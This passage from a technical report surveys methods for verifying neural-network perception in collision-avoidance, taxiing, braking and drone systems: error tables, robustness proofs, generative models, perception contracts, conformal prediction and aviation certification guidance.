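| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The improvement came almost entirely from the choice of training images. Recall hardly changed, so the network missed about as many aircraft as before, but fewer of those missed detections led to near misses. A regulator comparing the detectors only by precision and recall would have found them nearly equal.

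Corso and colleagues tested only encounters in which both aircraft flew straight and almost head-on, in simulated scenery around one airport, and they trained only three networks per method. They assumed that false alarms cannot cause collisions, which is reasonable with one intruder but not in crowded airspace, where an unnecessary climb could lead towards another aircraft. They say that their method offers no safety guarantee and that the detectors would need separate validation.

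### Working out what the controller needs

A team that buys or builds a detector needs to know how good it has to be. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, derived an answer from the controller. They replaced the detector with three numbers: its horizontal field of view and two numbers, x₀ and y₀, that describe how detection becomes less likely with distance. At a range of r metres, between 200 and 1,000, the probability of detection is

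y₀ × (1 − r / x₀).

With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 metres, for instance, the detector finds 55% of aircraft at 900 metres, 60% at 800 and 65% at 700. Suppose the aircraft close at 100 metres per second and the camera takes one image per second. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the intruder in all three images is 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.35, or about 6%.

The researchers then looked for every combination of the three numbers that kept the probability of a near miss below 0.3. They simulated 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations, about 35 million in total. They used these results to test a faster method, which runs one encounter at a time and concentrates on combinations that look safe but need more evidence. Because similar detectors should have similar failure rates, each result counts partly towards neighbouring combinations. A combination enters the safe set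 once there is 95% confidence that it meets the limit. On the pendulum, this method found most of the safe set in 500 simulated runs, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid.

A detector team can test the resulting specification without access to the controller. It states only how often the detector must find an aircraft at each distance, so nobody has to define an aircraft in terms of pixels. However, the threshold of 0.3 is lenient. All the encounters would have ended in a near miss without an advisory, so a detector could meet the requirement even if nearly three in ten still ended in one. With TCAS on one aircraft, about one in eight near misses remain, although in a different set of encounters.

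The three numbers also leave out the background, the weather and the type of aircraft. To be cautious, the researchers chose detection curves that lay at or below those of two real networks. In 200 test encounters, these curves produced more near misses than the networks did. This suggests that the simplification overestimates the risk, at least in simulated images like those used to draw the curves.

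### ViSafe in simulation and in flight

ViSafe shows how much the background can matter. Kapoor and colleagues tested it in 12,000 simulated encounters, covering three approach directions and ten combinations of weather and light. They sent the simulated images to the same computer the drone carries. Every encounter would have broken the separation limit without an avoidance manoeuvre. They then flew similar encounters with real drones.

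| Intruder's position | Simulated encounters | Limit broken | Test flights | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 6,000 | 605 | 6 | 0 |
| Below the horizon | 6,000 | 5,466 | 6 | 4 |

With the same controller, the system prevented about 90% of the simulated violations when the background was sky and about 9% when it was ground. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the vision system, which fails to keep a steady track when the background changes quickly.

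There were no violations in five more flights, including two in which the aircraft closed at 144 kilometres per hour. These tests show the system can work at high speed, but they are too few to establish a failure rate. Even zero violations in six flights is compatible with a true rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. According to the paper's abstract, ViSafe "consistently ensures self-separation across diverse scenarios", yet about half of all simulated encounters broke the limit.

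ViSafe controls the drone with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the drone may approach the edge of the safe region. The formula comes with a proof that the drone will stay in that region, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the proof applies only if the perception stage never misses an intruder. A proof about a lookup-table controller that relies on a learned detector has the same limitation.

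The detector also determines how much time the controller has. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that it can track an aircraft reliably once the aircraft is 14 pixels across in the image. That happens at 287 metres for the smaller of their two intruders and at 525 metres for the larger. Because the larger one was also faster, both distances left roughly 13 to 14 seconds in a head-on approach.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

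Simulations can estimate how often a pipeline fails, but they cover only the encounters that someone runs. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) found a way to calculate the failure probability exactly for a simplified model of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. The simplified model divides distance into five bands and heading into three.

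The researchers ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network detects this with probability 4,748 / 7,035, or 67.5%. A similar table covers the distance from the centreline. In the model, these two tables replace the camera and the network. Together they hold 34 probabilities, whereas a single image has 216,000 readings. They would be no larger for a network with a billion parameters.

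The system then becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each one to the next. At every step, the model draws an estimated state from the error tables, looks up the controller's action for that estimate and moves the aircraft accordingly. If the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network estimates both position and heading correctly with probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 57%. With probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 26%, it estimates the position correctly but the heading as left, and the controller turns the aircraft right unnecessarily. An extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes the code.

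A program called a model checker can follow all these possibilities at once. It calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. One such calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. The researchers consider short horizons sufficient because the system steers only from one waypoint to the next.

They also added a guard that checks for activity patterns in the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails this check, the system takes another, and if a set number fail in a row, it hands control to the pilot. About 82% of the images passed. The network placed the heading in the right band for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. The guard lowered the calculated probability of both kinds of failure, with only a small chance of a handover. Boeing was more interested in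 these trends than in the exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage.

The error tables are estimates, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the results. Calculating these was much slower, and they could not go beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out any error that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the answer "right", but that count is still compatible with a true error rate of 0.14%, and only a proof about the network could rule such errors out.

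### Controllers designed around an error table

An error table can also help to design the controller. In the heading counts, the network output "left" 4,360 times, but the aircraft was heading left in only 2,010 of those cases, or 46%. Its "right" outputs were correct 87% of the time. A controller that makes the same sharp correction for both outputs ignores this difference, and it might do better to wait for a second "left" before turning. The case for waiting is stronger in ordinary taxiing if the aircraft points straight ahead more often than in the test images, because a larger share of the "left" outputs will then be false.

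Computers can search for such rules. Păsăreanu and colleagues built on DeepDECS, a search method that Radu Calinescu and colleagues published in 2024. It combines the network's error rates with a Markov model of the rest of the system, then looks for controllers that meet stated safety limits and offer the best trade-offs between other goals. Calinescu and colleagues tried it in simulation on a collision-avoiding mobile robot and a system that keeps a driver attentive.

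*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a method that starts with a simple model of the perception errors and finds a controller that is safe under that model. It then searches for simulated runs in which the controller fails with the real perception network. The method uses each failure to improve the error model, and the process repeats until the search finds no more failures. In simulated lane keeping and automatic braking, this produced controllers that stayed safe in the tests despite perception failures.

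These methods keep the decision stage small enough to inspect, but they tie it to one detector. If engineers retrain that detector or change the camera, they must remeasure its error rates and may need a new controller.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images the system will meet in use come from a fixed distribution and that the test images are independent samples from it. The Markov chain adds a third assumption, that the error at each step is independent of the previous one. However, consecutive frames tend to share their errors, as in the earlier example of the stopped vehicle.

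The model of the TaxiNet guard assumes that images fail the check independently, each with probability 17.9%. Three failures in a row, which trigger a handover, then have a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%. But the three images come from the same place within a short time. If whatever caused the first failure is still there, the others will fail too, and the probability of a handover approaches 17.9%.

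Averaging over different conditions causes a similar error. Suppose a detector misses an aircraft in 10% of frames against the sky and in 90% against the ground, and both backgrounds are equally common. Its error table shows a miss rate of 50%, and the Markov chain gives five misses in a row a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3%. The true probability is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.9⁵, which is about 30%.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this problem by measuring a separate error table for each environmental condition and building a Markov chain from each table. With one table for the sky and another for the ground, this method would give the right answer in the example above. The method requires labelled images from every condition, and it does not help with errors that persist within a condition, such as those caused by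 a dirty lens on a clear day.

Persistent errors also affect the belief state. If nine distance readings each have an independent error of about 30 metres, their average has an error of about 10 metres, and a tracker that assumes independence will report a correspondingly narrow belief. If the network overestimates the distance by 30 metres every time, the average is still 30 metres too high. The true state may then lie outside the belief, and the controller will weigh the table's scores over the wrong states even if its calculation is correct.

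## Bounding the errors of the perception stage

Error tables and belief states depend on how often the network makes each error, so they are unreliable when errors persist or conditions change. A firm limit on the size of the error would avoid this problem. If the estimated range were always within 10 metres of the true range, it would not matter whether successive errors were independent. Nobody can run the network on every possible image to establish such a limit, so researchers obtain a guarantee for a smaller set of inputs and need an assumption to connect those inputs with what the sensor will record.

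| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes about the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every image very close to one recorded image | New images will be that close to a recorded one |
| Image generator | Every image that a trained generator can draw | The generator can draw whatever the camera may record |
| Sensor geometry | Every reading that geometry predicts from a given region | The scene is known and the sensor has no faults |
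| Perception contract | Every estimate within a stated error | The network's errors stay within that limit |
| Conformal prediction | A stated share of future cases | Future cases resemble those used for calibration |

### Robustness around one image

Local robustness means that a network's output stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. For an image x and a radius ε, the property is

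f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no reading differs from x by more than ε.

If ε is two brightness levels out of 255, each of the 921,600 readings from the aircraft camera can take five values, so one proof of this kind covers about 10^644,000 images. The verifier calculates a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output over the whole set, layer by layer, without testing the images individually. If the bounds on the last layer are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, as Reluplex does, and bounds each case separately.

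The tool α,β-CROWN works this way, and it won the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2025 and 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task consists of a network, one image, a radius and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

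The 2026 benchmarks range from the ACAS Xu prototypes, with 300 units each, to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. They also include vision transformers. The tools may not solve every task involving a listed network, and a task's difficulty depends on the radius as well as the network's size.

Even a proof about the inputs around one image can depend on how the computer rounds its arithmetic. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample as decisive only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when they ran the network in one fixed software version. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases, other software might still produce a different result.

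A more basic limit is that the radius has to be small. In the earlier example, the distant aircraft's pixels differ from the sky by 100 brightness levels. An image halfway between this one and one of the empty sky differs from both by 50 levels. A detector robust to changes of 50 levels around both originals would have to report both an aircraft and no aircraft for that halfway image, so the radius must be below 50. But when the aircraft moves sideways by its own width, some pixels change by 100 levels, and the proof no longer applies.

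Covering the gaps with more recorded images would produce far too many to check. The eight numbers that described light, weather and dirt had 1.5 billion combinations. One image for each combination at each of 307,200 aircraft positions would make 4.5 × 10¹⁴ images. One competition timetable that Ladner and colleagues give as an example allows 3.6 minutes per image, so a single computer would need about three billion years.

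Robustness also does not imply that the answer is right. A detector that reports "no intruder" for every image is perfectly robust. Someone has to label the central image, and the proof then extends that label to its immediate neighbours.

### A generator in front of the controller

Noise on individual pixels is a poor model of how a runway's appearance changes because it leaves out differences in lighting and skid marks, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. As in *Generate and Verify*, they used a trained image generator to describe the set of images the camera might record.

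Their test case was an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The system reduces each frame to a grey image of 8 × 16 pixels. Like TaxiNet, its network estimates the distance from the centreline, p, and the heading error, θ, and a one-line formula sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The decision stage is as easy to inspect as a table, so the difficulty lies in the perception stage.

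The generator's inputs are p, θ and two extra numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. It was trained on 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues fed its output into the perception network, forming a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

They then divided p and θ into 128 bands each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles the system could choose, whatever the two extra numbers were. From these angles and the equations of motion, they computed the set of cells the aircraft might occupy next. They then used dynamic programming to mark every cell from which the aircraft might eventually leave the runway. The calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go, so some marked cells may be harmless, but every unmarked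 cell is certainly safe for the generator's images.

The system passed from any position on the runway if the heading error was fairly small. The marked cells were near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn back. A second calculation started from all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of possible states shrank to a small region around the centreline and stayed there.

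These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To see what it leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance.

The measure exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which drew the runway only as it looks between two centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would have left out every view with a dash. In the worst match for the chosen generator, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly different angle.

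High recall is still weak evidence about a real runway. Recall is measured on the training images, so it can't show whether the generator fails to produce rain, darkness or a skid mark 300 metres further on. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced unrealistic images near the limits. This hardly affected recall, but it shows that the researchers partly chose which images the proof covers.

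### Reducing the overestimate

An analysis that overestimates too much marks every cell as possibly unsafe, so it proves nothing. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) identified two causes of overestimation in the taxiing study and reduced both.

The original method overestimates the range of possible positions partly because it treats the aircraft's position and the correction to it as unrelated. Suppose the aircraft is 1 to 2 metres from the centreline and the controller always halves the distance. The aircraft will then be 0.5 to 1 metre away. The method instead subtracts every possible correction, from 0.5 to 1 metre, from every possible position, which gives a range of 0 to 1.5 metres, three times as wide as the true one. Cai and colleagues added the equations of motion to the analysis of the network, so that each position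 stays linked to its own correction.

The other cause is the grid, because the method rounds the set of possible states up to whole cells after each step and the excess accumulates. Analysing two steps as one larger network halves the number of roundings. In the taxiing problem, the final set of states around the centreline covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 with linked corrections, and 240 with two steps at a time.

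Cai and colleagues also analysed an automatic brake with the same kind of inputs as the braking table, the distance to a stopped car and the speed. The grid had 10,000 cells, and the generator drew images with 24 times as many values as in the taxiing study. At 20 decisions per second, simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells. These are the cells that the analysis could prove safe:

| Steps analysed together | Cells proved safe |
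|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

The zero result comes from the grid. A car travelling at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres per step, but the cells are 60 centimetres long. As soon as part of the starting cell overlaps the next one, the method counts the whole next cell as reachable, so after 100 steps the car appears to have hit the obstacle. With fewer decisions per second, the car moves further between roundings. At five decisions per second, only 3.5% of cells remained undecided, although the brake performed slightly worse and simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a better controller and one that is easier to verify.

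The braking networks had convolutional layers, and one version also had two of the attention layers used in transformers. These networks are a large advance on those in the 2023 competition for closed-loop verification, which, according to Cai and colleagues, generally had a few dozen units. But the four extra numbers that describe the scene could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01, so the proof covers only small changes in the car's surroundings.

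### Allowing for images the generator misses

A real image almost never matches a generated one exactly. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a generator with a form of local robustness. It assumes that every image the camera can record in a given state lies within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce for that state. If the controller is safe for all images within ε of any generated image, it is then safe for all real images.

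The assumption must hold even for the worst image in any state and under any conditions. Ma and colleagues tested it by searching for the closest generated match to each image in a separate test set. The average error fell quickly as they increased the number of extra inputs to the generator. But an average cannot confirm a claim about the worst case, and one unusual image farther than the assumed distance from every generated image would invalidate the guarantee.

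To save computation, they checked a random sample of starting states instead of a full grid. For each one, the verifier had to show that the vehicle stays safe for K steps, whatever the generator's extra numbers are. If a share v of N sampled states passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

The sample had 2,000 states and the confidence level was 95%, so the formula subtracts about 3 percentage points from the share of states that pass. If 1,900 pass, the guarantee is that a new state passes with probability at least 92%. If all 2,000 pass, the guarantee rises to 97%, though a sharper formula for that case would give 99.85%. The guarantee holds only if the new state comes from the same distribution as the sample.

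Ma and colleagues used the verifier both during and after training. They penalised a controller if the range of states it might reach grew quickly, and they trained more often on the starting states that were hardest to verify. In simulated taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and with a model car in a miniature city, their method gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three existing methods. The greyscale images were small, 8 × 16 pixels in the driving and taxiing tests and 64 × 64 for the drone. They name high-resolution images as a problem for further research.

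### Regions that see the same image

If the scene is fully known, geometry can predict the image without a trained generator. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a scene as a set of coloured triangles. Whether a corner of a triangle appears in a given column of the image depends on the camera's position:

column = l(x₀ − x) / w(z − z₀), rounded down.

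Here x₀ and z₀ are the corner's sideways and forward coordinates, x and z are the camera's, l is the focal length, and w is the width of one pixel on the sensor. A similar formula gives the row. Because of the rounding, the camera can move a little without changing the column. As long as every corner stays in its pixel, the image stays the same.

Space therefore divides into regions, and the camera records the same image from every point within a region. The verifier runs the network once for each region, moves the region according to the network's command, divides the result into new regions and repeats. This makes enumeration possible again because a small volume of space contains a finite number of regions. The network can be any size because the verifier only has to run it.

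The number of regions grows quickly with the resolution. Habeeb and colleagues modelled a drone camera with 49 × 49 pixels. A corner 10 metres ahead stays in the same column while this camera moves up to 15 centimetres sideways. With 1,920 columns, the limit would be under 4 millimetres. Each additional corner adds its own limits, and the image stays constant only where all of them hold.

In the experiments, the drone started somewhere in a cube one centimetre wide and flew 9.5 metres along a road with obstacles. The basic method ran out of time after 30 minutes in most of the safe scenes. A version that groups regions with the same command proved them safe in 3 to 40 minutes each, although the most complex scene required a smaller starting region. A cubic metre contains a million one-centimetre cubes, and checking them all at three minutes each would take nearly six years.

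The method was more immediately useful for finding collisions. In seven scenes where collisions were rare, it found between one and twelve within half an hour, while random simulation found none.

The guarantee assumes that nothing in the scene moves, the drone always faces the same way, and the camera has no noise. In practice, two frames taken from the same spot differ slightly, so regions with identical images do not exist. Habeeb and colleagues cite a comparison in which 93.3% of the behaviour that was safe in simulation was also safe on a real track. That rate is encouraging for testing but too low for a proof.

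### The racing car and its lidar

Lidar readings are distances, so their geometry is simpler than a camera's. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, studied a small car that drives through corridors with right-angled turns. Its lidar has 1,081 rays, and each measures

(distance to the wall) / cos(angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall).

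An end-to-end network turns these readings into a steering angle. The verifier had to show that, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide, the car stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

The difficulty is that a ray may hit one wall or another depending on exactly where the car is. Each possibility creates a separate case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained networks that read only some of the rays:

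| Rays | Networks tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 verified |
| 41 | 2 | 1 verified from 98 of 100 parts of the starting strip |
| 61 | 2 | none verified |

Verifying the network with 41 rays took about two weeks of processor time. Only around a tenth of the time in these experiments went on the network. Most of the rest went on the motion of the car and the geometry of the rays, so a faster network verifier would not have helped much.

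Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions, ten times with each of the 12 networks that used 21 rays. Of the 120 runs, 109 were safe with most reflective surfaces covered, but only 76 were safe with them uncovered. A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that the lidar reports open space where there is a wall, and the verified model did not include this fault. In the uncovered corridor, one of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs, while an unverified network of the same size was safe in eight.

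### Stating the error as a contract

Another approach models only the perception error and leaves the sensor out of the proof. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) uses a random error that depends on the state, much like the TaxiNet error tables. A perception contract, described earlier, instead sets firm limits on the error.

A contract works well with a table because the inspector only has to check more cells. If the perception error is at most e, the controller may use the action from any cell within e of the true state, so the inspector has to check that all those actions are safe in that state.

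The braking table from the start of this report shows how this works. Suppose the contract permits an error of 10% in distance and 1 metre per second in closing speed. When the estimated distance is 10 metres, the true distance may be as little as 10 / 1.1 = 9.1 metres. When the estimated speed is just under 5 metres per second, the true speed may be almost 6, and the car then needs 6 + 6²/10 = 9.6 metres to brake. The same calculation for the other cells where the table says "hold" gives these results for the three with the least room:

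| Cell | Shortest true distance | Highest true closing speed | Distance needed | Safe to hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 m, under 5 m/s | 9.1 m | 6 m/s | 9.6 m | no |
| 25 to 50 m, 5 to 10 m/s | 22.7 m | 11 m/s | 23.1 m | no |
| 50 m or more, 10 to 15 m/s | 45.5 m | 16 m/s | 41.6 m | yes |

The table was safe for exact inputs but fails in two cells under this contract. Either of two changes would make both cells safe, and neither requires reasoning about pixels. The table's designer can move the 10-metre and 25-metre limits out to 11 and 26 metres, which causes more false alarms, or the perception team can reduce the error in distance from 10% to 4%.

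The same check is feasible for ACAS Xu. Suppose errors could shift each of five inputs (range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds) by one grid step in either direction. Each state would then have 3⁵ = 243 possible cells. Checking 120 million states would take 29 billion lookups, or about half a minute at a billion per second. To cover whole encounters, a backward search like Bak and Tran's would have to follow every advisory that the permitted errors could produce.

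A contract also accounts for persistent errors, because the proof covers every sequence of errors within the limit, including a range estimate that is 10% too high in every frame.

Missed aircraft are harder to include in an error bound, because a detector that reports nothing has no error in metres. The contract then needs another condition, such as requiring the detector to report every aircraft within 500 metres. Kapoor and colleagues' proof relied on a condition of this kind, but their detector often failed to meet it when the aircraft appeared against the ground.

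The remaining task is to show that the network satisfies its contract. Chiao Hsieh and colleagues (2022) worked out from the controller how large the perception error could be in each state without endangering the vehicle. They then measured how often real perception networks for lane keeping and for a farm robot stayed within those limits, which gives a proof for the controller but only test results for the networks. Yangge Li and colleagues (2023) applied contracts to automatic landing and searched for the lighting conditions in which the perception network was accurate enough.

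Sarah Dean and colleagues (2020) derived a limit on the perception error from the training data. They assumed that the error grows no faster than a certain rate as the vehicle moves away from the states in which the training images were taken. The error is then guaranteed to stay within a limit if the controller keeps the vehicle near those states. However, the growth rate is itself an estimate, and a change in the weather can alter the image even if the vehicle hasn't moved.

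### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an error limit from test results alone, whatever the network's size or design. Suppose an engineer records the largest range error in each of 99 test flights and sets the limit at the 95th smallest of these values. If the next flight is drawn in the same way as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 95, and so within the limit, is at least 95%.

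In general, the limit for n test flights and a permitted failure rate α is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The engineer can then put this limit into a contract and check the table as before. If the other parts of the proof hold, the controller is safe on at least 95% of flights.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that uses conformal prediction for networks and inputs that are too large for its exact methods. Its developers note that the result is then only probabilistic.

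The ranking uses whole flights rather than single frames because a 5% failure rate per frame allows a failure in up to half of all ten-frame sequences. Ranking the errors in single frames would give many more values for the same effort, but frames from the same flight resemble each other, so thousands of them may contain little more information than one.

The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If one flight in ten is at dusk and the limit fails on half of those, the overall failure rate can still be 5%. Separate limits for day and dusk would fix this, provided there are enough flights for each. The calculation doesn't cover conditions missing from the test flights, such as the first snow of the year.

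A very low failure rate also requires many test flights. The method can give a limit only if the number of flights, n, is at least 1/α − 1, where α is the failure rate. That means 19 flights for a 5% failure rate, 999 for 0.1%, and almost a billion for one in a billion.

### What certifiers accept

Under European and American guidance for airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft is acceptable only if it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone. None of the methods above can replace those hours for a camera in open airspace.

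The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead asks for evidence of how the developer built and tested the learned component, an approach it calls learning assurance. Under the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent them, and keeps the test data independent of the training data. The developer also estimates how well the results will carry over to new inputs, tests whether small changes to an input cause large changes in the output, and monitors the system in use.

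Formal proofs can provide part of the evidence for such a case. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods for a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part. The verification competition includes a network for the same task in its benchmarks. The inputs for this task are sensor readings with known physical meanings and ranges, so an engineer can state the required properties much more easily than for a network that processes camera images.

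The concept paper is guidance and has no legal force. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. It applies to systems that assist people or share tasks with them, so a drone that avoids other aircraft without human supervision would probably fall outside it. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

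SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been jointly writing a more detailed process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The planned first edition covers supervised learning with networks that don't change after training, so it excludes networks that continue to learn in flight.

These limits favour a detector that is trained on labelled images and then frozen, with a table that acts on its output. Both documents cover this kind of detector, and the table can go through the established process for aviation software. Neither document covers reinforcement learning, which is how the racing car's network learned to steer. An end-to-end controller that learned by imitating recorded pilots would count as supervised learning, but it would have no separate decision stage to check, and its developer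 would have to show that the recordings represent every situation in which the controller must act.
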